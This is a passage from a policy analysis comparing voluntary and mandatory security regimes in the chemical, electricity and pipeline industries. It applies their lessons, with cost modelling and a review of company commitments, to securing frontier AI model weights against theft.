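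The 7 percent figure may exaggerate the gap, since many of the 15,000 facilities were not especially dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security later identified about 3,400 where an attack could affect more than 1,000 people. But the department did not know how many of the 3,400 had joined a voluntary program, and it could not enter most of them without permission. By mid-2005 its experts had visited 38 chemical facilities to assess their weaknesses.

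Chemical sites on waterways are a useful comparison because a 2002 law had already made security plans compulsory there. The Coast Guard had approved plans for all 238 sites and inspected every one. It accepted the ACC's code as a way to comply. This doesn't prove that the waterfront sites were harder to attack, but the government at least knew that each had a plan and had begun to carry it out.

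By 2005 the ACC wanted a federal law, partly because it thought every chemical facility should have to do what its members were already doing. A chemical workers' union argued that spending money on security should not put companies at a disadvantage to those that didn't. Maryland and New York had also passed chemical security laws, and some associations preferred one federal rule to many state ones.

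The industry was divided, however. The refiners' association warned that companies would share less information with the department if it became their regulator. Most companies that GAO contacted saw no need for a law or were undecided. One industry-affiliated research center argued that the threat of regulation was already enough to make companies act.

### What the chemical mandate required

In October 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate high-risk chemical facilities, without waiting for an attack on one. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the next year.

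A facility that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The department then decided which facilities were high-risk and placed each of those in one of four tiers. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 facilities under its latest method and found 3,500 of them, or 12 percent, to be high-risk, according to GAO. The others had no further duties under the program.

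A high-risk facility had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards covering areas such as theft, access and computer security. The standards specified the results required and let the facility choose how to achieve them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, but the university could control who enters the building. The law also barred the department from rejecting a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. Officials reviewed the plan, visited the site and later inspected it. If a facility ignored an order, they could fine it up to $25,000 a day or order it to close.

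This flexibility slowed reviews because officials had to judge each plan separately. By November 2013 they had inspected and approved 362 plans, about 8 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014). Earlier that year, GAO had estimated that clearing the backlog would take seven to nine years.

A mandate can also miss companies that don't report. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The depot had never told the department that it held large amounts of ammonium nitrate, one of the listed chemicals. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that, according to a 2014 review, other facilities might also have failed to report.

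In December 2014 Congress authorized the program for four years, instead of renewing it through short-term spending laws, and let facilities in the two lower-risk tiers certify their own plans. Few facilities did, and the department reduced the backlog mainly by speeding up its own reviews. About 900 facilities were still waiting in July 2015, and by 2019 the department had eliminated the backlog, according to GAO.

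Evidence of what the program achieved is limited. 3E, a trade publication, cites a department study that found a 60 percent increase in security at covered facilities. But the department was assessing its own program, and GAO found in 2018 that the department did not evaluate how much its inspections had reduced facilities' vulnerability. GAO also reported in 2020 that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for these facilities in more than ten years.

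The inspections provide better evidence. Kelly Murray, who led chemical security at CISA, said in a statement published by HSToday that by 2023 officials were conducting about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. Facilities then had to add these gaps to their plans and fix them. Many facilities still had weaknesses 16 years after the rules began, but inspectors were finding them.

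### Back to voluntary help

CFATS expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The objection came from Senator Rand Paul, who has also refused a long renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law. The program therefore ended because Congress missed a deadline, not because anyone had shown that chemical plants no longer needed it.

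CISA moved staff to ChemLock, a voluntary program that gives chemical facilities free advice, training and assessments, according to NAM's *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. Facilities have to ask for help, so the program misses companies that don't know or don't care that they have a problem. In November 2023 Murray estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed since the expiry. CISA also estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed protection, according to Chemistry World. Both estimates are projections from earlier rates by an agency that wanted its powers back, but they are plausible.

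Facilities also lost the ability to have people checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. CISA had been checking about 9,000 people a month. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) recommended that CISA offer such checks voluntarily, but the department rejected the recommendation, according to Legis1's summary of the report.

The voluntary program then shrank. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and the agency reduced or eliminated services, including most on-site assessments. Industry representatives told GAO that they had less contact with CISA about weaknesses after it lost experienced staff. The administration also proposed eliminating ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog whose author had suggested incentives for companies to take part.

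It is hard to say how much security has changed since the mandate expired, because facilities no longer have to report their chemicals and inspectors no longer visit. The period is also a poor test of voluntary help, since the government cut the staff who provided it. But it does show that a government may not maintain a strong voluntary program after dropping a mandate.

Two of the industry's main associations, the ACC and the distributors' association (since renamed the Alliance for Chemical Distribution), now support reviving the mandate, according to 3E. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida tried to revive it through an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had still not restored the program when GAO published its report in September 2026.

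### Electricity's voluntary rules

In November 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. Utilities draw power from one another when demand is high, so one company's mistake can disrupt its neighbors. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them.

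NERC had a different problem from the ACC. Its rules reached most of the industry, but it had no legal power to enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The local utility's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. A US-Canadian investigation found that the utility had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, and its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory.

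NERC asked for the power to enforce its rules, and Congress provided it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act created a form of co-regulation in which NERC writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and both can enforce them. Complying can be expensive, though many utilities can pass the cost on to customers.

The new law also covered cybersecurity, although hackers did not cause the 2003 blackout. NERC had adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard in 2003, under which companies certified the security of their own control centers. It remained voluntary until June 2006, according to FERC. That August, NERC submitted eight Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which covered areas such as staff training, access to computers and recovery after an attack. FERC approved them in January 2008, and most companies had until the end of 2009 to comply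 in full.

Industry kept a great deal of control. A draft standard needed the support of two-thirds of the industry members voting before NERC's board could approve it, and this process typically took years. FERC could order NERC to write a standard or send a weak one back, but could not rewrite it. Wellinghoff (2009), then FERC's chairman, pointed out to Congress in the *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* that members holding more than a third of the vote could block a standard they disliked. Drafters knew this and might weaken a standard in advance. Wellinghoff considered the process unsuitable for national security, partly because many of the voters could not see classified information about the threats.

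### Letting utilities decide what was critical

Under the first mandatory standards, each company used its own risk assessment to decide which of its power plants, substations and control centers were "critical assets". It then listed the computers essential to running them. Most of the other requirements applied only to those computers, so a company that named no critical assets could avoid most of the work.

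Many companies identified no critical assets. In a NERC survey covering the second half of 2008, only 31 percent of the companies that responded had identified a critical asset, and only 23 percent had identified a critical computer system. Twenty-nine percent of companies that owned or ran power plants had identified a critical asset, as had fewer than 63 percent of transmission line owners. In a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), NERC's chief security officer suggested that some companies had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added items to the list. Assante advised them to assume that everything was critical until they could show otherwise.

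Some companies may have been avoiding the rules, but there was also an honest explanation. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its largest single component, so they were used to thinking that no single plant or substation was essential. That reasoning works for a storm or a broken machine, but a hacker could disable several substations at once, or take control of equipment and misuse it instead of turning it off.

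Wellinghoff noted that the survey also counted small and large companies equally. Suppose three large companies own 90 percent of a region's generating capacity and seven small ones own the rest. If only the three large companies name critical assets, just 30 percent of companies have done so, even though they own 90 percent of the capacity. The survey therefore could not measure how much of the grid was missing from the lists. Wellinghoff still considered it evidence of a serious gap in protection.

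FERC had already told NERC to arrange for outsiders to review the lists. NERC eventually replaced the companies' own assessments with fixed criteria, which FERC proposed approving in its 2011 *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*. A power plant, for example, would count as critical if it could generate at least 1,500 megawatts. FERC approved Version 4 in 2012, but a newer version replaced it before it took effect. The newer version has been in force since July 2016. It sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact and sets lighter duties for the low group.

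Fixed criteria make it harder to leave out an important plant, but they give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. An owner can divide a large plant's control systems so that no single one affects 1,500 megawatts, and follow the lighter rules. Dividing the systems may also improve security, because an intruder who breaks into one can do less damage.

### Penalties and results

The 2005 Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to more than $1.5 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In one of the largest cases, in 2019, a group of related companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards, 13 of which NERC considered serious. NERC withheld the companies' names to avoid helping attackers, but the press identified them as Duke Energy. If so, the fine was about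 0.04 percent of the company's annual revenue, and the case probably embarrassed its managers more than it hurt its finances.

The standards gave regulators a way to find and punish weak security, but there is less evidence about how much safer they made the grid. In 2009 FERC had no measure of the standards' effectiveness, and Wellinghoff said they were not sufficient to prevent attacks. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2019 GAO found the standards did not fully address all the practices in NIST's cybersecurity framework. Hackers have not caused a major US blackout since the standards were introduced, but they had not caused one before then either, so this is weak evidence that the standards worked.

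### Pipelines

Pipeline companies followed voluntary security guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA had the legal power to set cybersecurity rules for pipelines but had chosen not to use it. Before 2021, it offered to review the defenses of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. Colonial postponed the review, and its chief executive later blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

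In May 2021 criminals broke into Colonial's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company stopped delivering fuel for six days, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022), and drivers lined up at gas stations. It isn't clear that the review would have prevented the attack.

TSA issued its first compulsory directive within three weeks. Companies that ran critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and compare their defenses with the formerly voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protections, which TSA kept secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that trade associations complained that TSA consulted too little and that its detailed rules did not suit every company's systems. Companies sent TSA more than 380 requests to use alternative measures.

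In July 2022 TSA replaced the second directive with one that set out the results companies had to achieve, such as separating office computers from those that run the pipeline. TSA (2022) said it had developed the new directive with extensive industry input. TSA published the directive but kept companies' submissions confidential. No company had told TSA that the earlier rules disrupted its operations, so the feared harm may have been exaggerated. But the number of requests suggests the rules fitted many companies badly.

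### What pushed each industry into a mandate

| | Chemicals | Electricity | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear of terrorism after 2001, with no attack on a US plant | An accidental blackout in 2003 | A criminal attack in 2021 |
| Main weakness of the voluntary rules | Most facilities were outside the ACC's program | Some companies broke rules that nobody could enforce | Companies could put off reviews and ignore guidelines |
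| Industry's role | The ACC came to support a law, but others opposed one | NERC asked for enforcement powers and still writes the standards | Companies objected to the first rules and helped revise them |
| Time from trigger to security rules | Nearly six years | More than four years | Less than three weeks |
| Side effects | A long backlog and outdated guidance | Short lists of critical assets | Hundreds of requests for alternatives |

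In chemicals and electricity, the organization that ran the main voluntary program eventually asked for a mandate. This makes sense if members were paying for security that competitors or neighbors could neglect. A trade association can't fine a company that never joined, and NERC could do little about a member that ignored it. By contrast, TSA already had the power to mandate pipeline security, but only began to use it after drivers ran short of fuel.

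Mandates also caused problems. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise and assume they are secure once they finish. Flexible rules reduce this danger but require officials to judge every plan, which is how the chemical program fell so far behind. Voluntary programs can suffer from box-ticking too, as the outside checks under the ACC's code showed.

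All three of these industries ended up with mandates, so they can't be used to estimate how often voluntary security fails. Many other US companies still follow voluntary guidance such as NIST's framework. Mandates also aren't necessarily permanent. Congress let the chemical rules expire, and the Pentagon has suspended the outside checks in its CMMC program for contractors.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI?

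The chemical industry's biggest problem is less likely in frontier AI, because a partnership with only a handful of members could cover most of the leading US developers. The government would also have far fewer plans to review than the thousands that overwhelmed the chemical program. But the partnership would have to include cloud providers and other companies that store the developers' model weights, or thieves could steal the weights from them instead.

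Electricity is a closer comparison to AI, since in both industries one careless company can undo the others' efforts. AI developers may also join a program and then do less than they promised, as some utilities did. But a utility can see when a neighbor's failure affects its own lines, while an AI developer may never learn that a rival's model weights were stolen.

The event that would bring a mandate for AI developers may never come, because a theft of model weights could stay secret. The 2003 blackout and the Colonial attack were obvious to millions of people within days. Congress can act before an industry is attacked, as it did with the chemical law, but it passed that law only after the worst terrorist attack in US history.

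AI also lacks a regulator that already has the authority to act. After the Colonial attack, TSA could issue directives under laws passed years earlier. A similar response in AI would probably need a new law, unless officials interpreted an existing one broadly, as they did with export controls in June 2026. Some AI companies want binding rules, but their public requests have mostly concerned the testing and release of models.

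The utilities' short lists of critical assets suggest a risk in letting AI developers decide which of their own systems need the strongest protection. A developer might list the servers that run its best-known model and leave out an unreleased model or the code behind its training methods. A fixed threshold based on computing power would be harder to avoid, but could miss a small model trained with valuable new techniques. Officials could instead adopt Assante's approach and assume that every system holding weights or research code is critical unless the developer shows otherwise.

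Timing may be the hardest problem. Fixed criteria for protecting the grid's computers took effect almost 13 years after the 2003 blackout. TSA moved much faster, but had to rewrite its main directive within about a year. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would suffer from either a slow rule or a badly designed one.

A voluntary partnership could prepare a standard before anyone needs to enforce it. Developers and officials could test which SL4 measures work in practice, and Congress could later accept those measures as one way to comply with a law, much as the Coast Guard accepted the ACC's code. Companies that had invested early would not have to start again. But officials would still need the power to reject a weak standard and write a better one, which Congress did not give FERC.

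## Does voluntary participation last when security becomes expensive?

A voluntary partnership keeps improving security only as long as the developer considers each further step worth the expense. A developer that accepts free advice may still refuse to rebuild its data centers.

### When a company stays in

A company has a financial reason to take the next step if

*C* ≤ *B* + *I* + *M*

Here *C* is the step's total added cost to the company, including the cost of slower research and later releases. *B* is the private benefit, mainly a lower chance of losing valuable secrets. *I* is the value of any inducements, such as grants and legal protection, and *M* is the value of avoiding a mandate.

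Delay can be the largest part of the cost of security. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $30 million a week until a rival overtakes it. Releasing it six weeks late would cost the company $180 million, on top of what it spends on equipment and guards.

The balance can change after a company joins. If a new administration has no interest in legislating, *M* shrinks and the company has less reason to continue. Money already spent gives it a reason to stay, because a developer that has built an isolated network saves only the running costs by abandoning it. Companies are therefore most likely to balk just before a big investment. A company could do this without leaving the partnership by staying at SL3 for years while describing SL4 as a goal, and outsiders might not notice.

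### How much protection a company wants to buy

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 that helps to estimate the private benefit. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, and *L* the amount a breach would cost it. The expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance of a breach falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the company's net benefit is

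[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

Under the model's assumptions, each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar saves it only a dollar in expected losses.

Suppose a theft of model weights would cost a developer $1 billion and has a 40 percent chance of happening, for an expected loss of $400 million. Suppose also that spending *z* million dollars on security lowers the chance of theft from *v* to *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/100), so the first $100 million would halve it.

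| Spending ($ millions) | Chance of theft | Expected loss ($ millions) | Spending plus expected loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 27% | 267 | 317 |
| 100 | 20% | 200 | 300 |
| 150 | 16% | 160 | 310 |
| 200 | 13% | 133 | 333 |

The developer does best by spending $100 million on security and accepting a 20 percent chance of theft. Spending another $100 million would reduce its expected losses by only $67 million.

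Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of formula, the best amount to spend on security is never more than *vL*/*e*, or about 37 percent of the expected loss (*e* is about 2.718). In this example the ceiling is $147 million, and the best amount is 25 percent of the expected loss.

The 37 percent ceiling does not hold in every case. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples in which the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss, or close to 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. These examples assume that enough spending can remove some threats completely. Willemson also notes that nobody has shown that the original model's formulas match any real system.

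A partly built isolated network may not stop a foreign state, so most of the benefit could come from the last dollars spent. A developer might then do best to pay for the whole network or spend nothing on it.

Greater risk doesn't always justify more spending on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an appliance maker with several databases worth $100 million each. The company spends $4 million on one with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but less on one with an 80 percent chance, because the first few million dollars spent on the second database remove most of its risk. A developer could also spend less if it thinks the most capable states will breach its systems whatever it does.

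The model's biggest limitation for AI is that *L* includes only the company's own losses. A later version adds the harm to others. Suppose the theft in the example would also cost the rest of society $9 billion. The best amount to spend on security, counting everyone's losses, is then about $530 million, which would cut the chance of theft to about 6 percent. But the extra $430 million would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only about $137 million, so it would still spend only $100 million.

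The gap is much wider at SL5, where IFP estimates that full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. A single developer spending $20 billion would stay within the 37 percent ceiling only if its expected loss were at least $54 billion. Few developers would expect to lose that much, because a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, its customers and its computers.

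### Where participation could stop

No public figures show what each security level would cost a frontier developer, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the burden grows for a company protecting its algorithmic insights. The two lowest levels impose little burden because they mostly follow good industry practice. The third adds programs to detect disloyal insiders and divides the company's network into separate parts. At the top two levels, a developer might need sealed facilities that block stray electronic signals, and might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

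The table below illustrates that pattern with invented figures, all in millions of dollars. Each row covers only the step up from the previous level. The SL4 cost of 300 includes 180 lost to a six-week delay.

| Step | Added cost | Private benefit | Inducements | Value of avoiding a mandate | Total gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to SL2 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 | Takes the step |
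| SL2 to SL3 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 110 | Takes the step |
| SL3 to SL4 | 300 | 100 | 70 | 150 | 320 | Takes the step, narrowly |
| SL4 to SL5 | 2,000 | 120 | 200 | 300 | 620 | Refuses |

This developer stops at SL4 if its rivals cooperate. Suppose one rival refuses to go beyond SL3, releases its next model sooner, and takes $100 million worth of the developer's customers. SL4 then costs the developer $400 million. Suppose also that lawmakers would act if any leading company held out, as in the earlier example of a mandate threat. The developer can no longer prevent the mandate by cooperating, so it loses the $150 million benefit of avoiding one, and its gain from SL4 falls to $170 million. Because that is less than the cost, the developer now stops at SL3.

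The steps to SL2 and SL3 are worthwhile even without the threat of a mandate, since the first brings a gain of 65 for a cost of 20 and the second a gain of 90 for a cost of 80. A partnership could therefore appear to succeed for years, with every member meeting its early targets, and then stall at the level where defenses against foreign states begin.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

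In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

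On average, companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the scores of the individual companies.)

The three indicators on model weights covered cybersecurity practices, limits on who can access the weights, and a program to detect insider threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. Only Anthropic described an insider-threat program.

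These results roughly match what the participation condition predicts. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but far fewer showed that they had paid to protect their weights.

A low score doesn't prove that a company's security was weak. The commitments did not require companies to publish their defenses, and some had good reason to keep them secret. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. Still, each indicator had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping a thief.

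The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may have met an indicator through work it would have done anyway. They don't cover anything companies did after 2024. The security reviews reported in December 2026, which placed the two top scorers at SL3 or below, come closer to measuring actual defenses.

### Security promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also made security promises in their own safety policies. Several of these promises have become looser or more conditional since 2024.

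| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced detailed security requirements with broader outcomes, and stopped promising protection against distillation at its lower level |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for increasingly capable models, but said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
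| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |

OpenAI said it would use its clause only if it first confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced any adjustment publicly and checked that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. IFP had a more basic criticism, that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

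Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company keeps a public record of them. Its ASL-3 safety level does not correspond to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disloyal insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that stage came from users who got around a model's safeguards. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it doesn't cover a spy who wants the model for a foreign government.

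Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers whose models reach certain thresholds, including one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. But this is only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research and detailed logs of its internal AI development. It had launched the research projects by April 2026, according to its record of updates. The company grades itself publicly on its security goals but describes them as "not hard commitments". Outsiders can't use a promise to do research to hold the company to SL4, although research may eventually produce better defenses than a fixed checklist would.

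Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is partly convincing for model weights, since a spy may instead steal a similar model from a less careful rival. The argument is much weaker when one developer has a clear lead, because a spy then has nowhere else to get the best model.

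The earlier promises were also less firm than they looked. Someone at Anthropic notes in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. GovAI, a research organization, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that rivals will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company won't keep.

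According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold for AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. By its own reasoning, developers in this position should have roughly SL4 security. Anthropic was apparently still at SL3 or below, and its new policy, which it still listed as current on December 2, did not require it to close the gap.

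### What developers have paid for voluntarily

Anthropic then delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, an expensive step that its policy did not require. The main aims were to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei, who revealed the delay in late November, said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

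This is the best evidence that a leading developer will make a real sacrifice to protect its weights without a legal order. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay's full effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can recover much of the lost time by continuing to work while the training run waits. The estimate concerns technical progress, and Anthropic could still lose several weeks of sales if the finished model comes out later.

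The delay also served two purposes, so nobody can tell how much of it Anthropic would have accepted for security alone. The company disclosed the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so investors had little time to show whether they would tolerate many more like it.

A company may also gain more from such a decision than the Gordon-Loeb model includes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract recruits. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice influenced them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If that is right, one developer's spending can lead its rivals to improve their own practices. The effect is probably weaker for security, because recruits can't easily compare defenses that companies keep secret.

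OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay sales because of its own tests. But those tests concerned the model's behavior, and good behavior doesn't make a model harder to steal. The decision is therefore not evidence that OpenAI would delay a model because its weights were poorly protected.

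The move to new encryption comes closer to protecting against theft. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their own switch to newer standards, to the first half of 2027. Better encryption can stop an intruder from reading stolen or intercepted files, but it would not stop an employee who has permission to open them.

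The switch was also an unusually easy case for cooperation. Weak encryption would endanger a developer's customers and ordinary business as well as its weights, so the private benefit of switching is large. The standards already existed, and the two companies moved together, so neither fell behind. SL4 has none of these advantages, because its measures are less settled, much of the benefit goes to other people, and a rival can gain by refusing to adopt them.

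### Agreements that bind only if everyone signs

Anthropic's policy contains a one-sided version of a conditional agreement. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risks, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary. It makes a similar promise for as long as it has a clear lead.

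Anthropic's policy does not commit it to pausing when several developers are close together in capability and at least one is careless, the situation that worries security experts most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then. A foreign developer near the frontier could also keep the policy's condition for a pause from ever being met, whatever the American companies do.

A joint agreement could lead developers to adopt some protections they wouldn't adopt alone. Six developers could each promise to reach SL4 by a certain date, with the promises binding only once all six had signed. Each could then sign without fearing that a rival would take its customers, and in the table above, each would pay 300 and gain 320. The agreement still wouldn't give companies enough reason to pay for SL5, because its protection mainly benefits others. Even if every company takes part, the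 cost of 2,000 is far above the gain of 620.

Each member would also need to know whether the others had kept their commitments, because a developer that suspected a rival of cheating might quietly stop keeping its own. Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the policy's conditions apply. A shared team of testers could report to all six members whether each had passed, without revealing how any member's defenses work.

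The signatories might also choose a standard that is easy to meet. Mitch and colleagues expected an industry-run certification program to adopt more lenient requirements so that companies would join. Antitrust law could be another obstacle, but Congress could exempt agreements limited to security, and a public agency could approve the standard.

If the agreement took effect only once all six companies signed, any one of them could veto it. It could instead take effect with five, but the sixth would then have the advantage of releasing models sooner, so some outside pressure on that company would still be necessary.

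### Laws with a trigger

Congress could supply that pressure by passing a law now that takes effect only if a certain event occurs, such as a model reaching a specified level of capability. Developers would know in advance when SL4 would become compulsory and could start building the required security before then.

Anthropic's experience shows how difficult such a threshold is to define. The company revised its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It wrote that its newest model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain, and the next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a court would struggle to enforce a duty that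 depends on such a judgment, and a company that wanted to avoid the duty would have a strong incentive to wait for more evidence.

A failed security test would be a clearer trigger. Suppose independent testers tried to copy each developer's weights every year. A developer that stopped them could remain in the voluntary program, while one that failed and did not fix the problem within six months would come under compulsory rules. If SL4 costs 300 in the voluntary program and 450 under compulsory rules, which add inspections and paperwork, every company would rather pay 300. A rival could no longer gain by refusing, and no careful company would face the mandate because of someone else's failure.

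This depends on a law that Congress has not passed, and the program would be voluntary only in that a company could choose the cheaper way to comply. Some developers may accept that. Amodei's essay proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. In a passage Lifland quotes, security is among the risks companies would have to assess. Amodei would also let the government block training that presents an unacceptable risk. A company that already pays for protection may, like the chemical industry's main association, want its rivals to have to pay too.

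### Proof for customers and insurers

Customers could make up a developer's loss from adopting SL4, even without a law. In the example where one rival refuses SL4, adopting it costs the developer $400 million and gains it $170 million. The developer would break even if its customers paid $230 million more for a model with proven SL4 security. A few large buyers might be enough, especially cloud companies and governments.

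But most customers care about different risks. A bank wants to know that a developer won't leak the bank's files, and it may be satisfied with defenses against criminals. The bank loses little if a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights but not the bank's data.

US officials have long hoped that insurers could reward good security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the Department of Homeland Security's view that insurers could encourage better practices by basing premiums on how well a company protects itself. An insurer could require a red-team test before covering the theft of model weights, and charge less if the testers failed to copy the weights.

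Such a discount would still reflect only the losses the insurer covers. In the Gordon-Loeb example, cutting the chance of theft from 20 percent to about 6 percent would save an insurer about $137 million a year on a $1 billion policy. Even if the insurer passed all of those savings on to the developer, the discount would cover less than a third of the extra $430 million in security spending. An insurer that also covered harm to the public would have a stronger reason to demand better defenses, but developers would have no reason to buy that coverage unless the law made them liable for the harm.

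Insurance can also make a developer less careful. If a developer pays the same premium regardless of its security practices, it has less reason to prevent a theft because insurance would cover some of the loss. Insurers would need good evidence to set accurate premiums, and there is little available because there are so few frontier developers.
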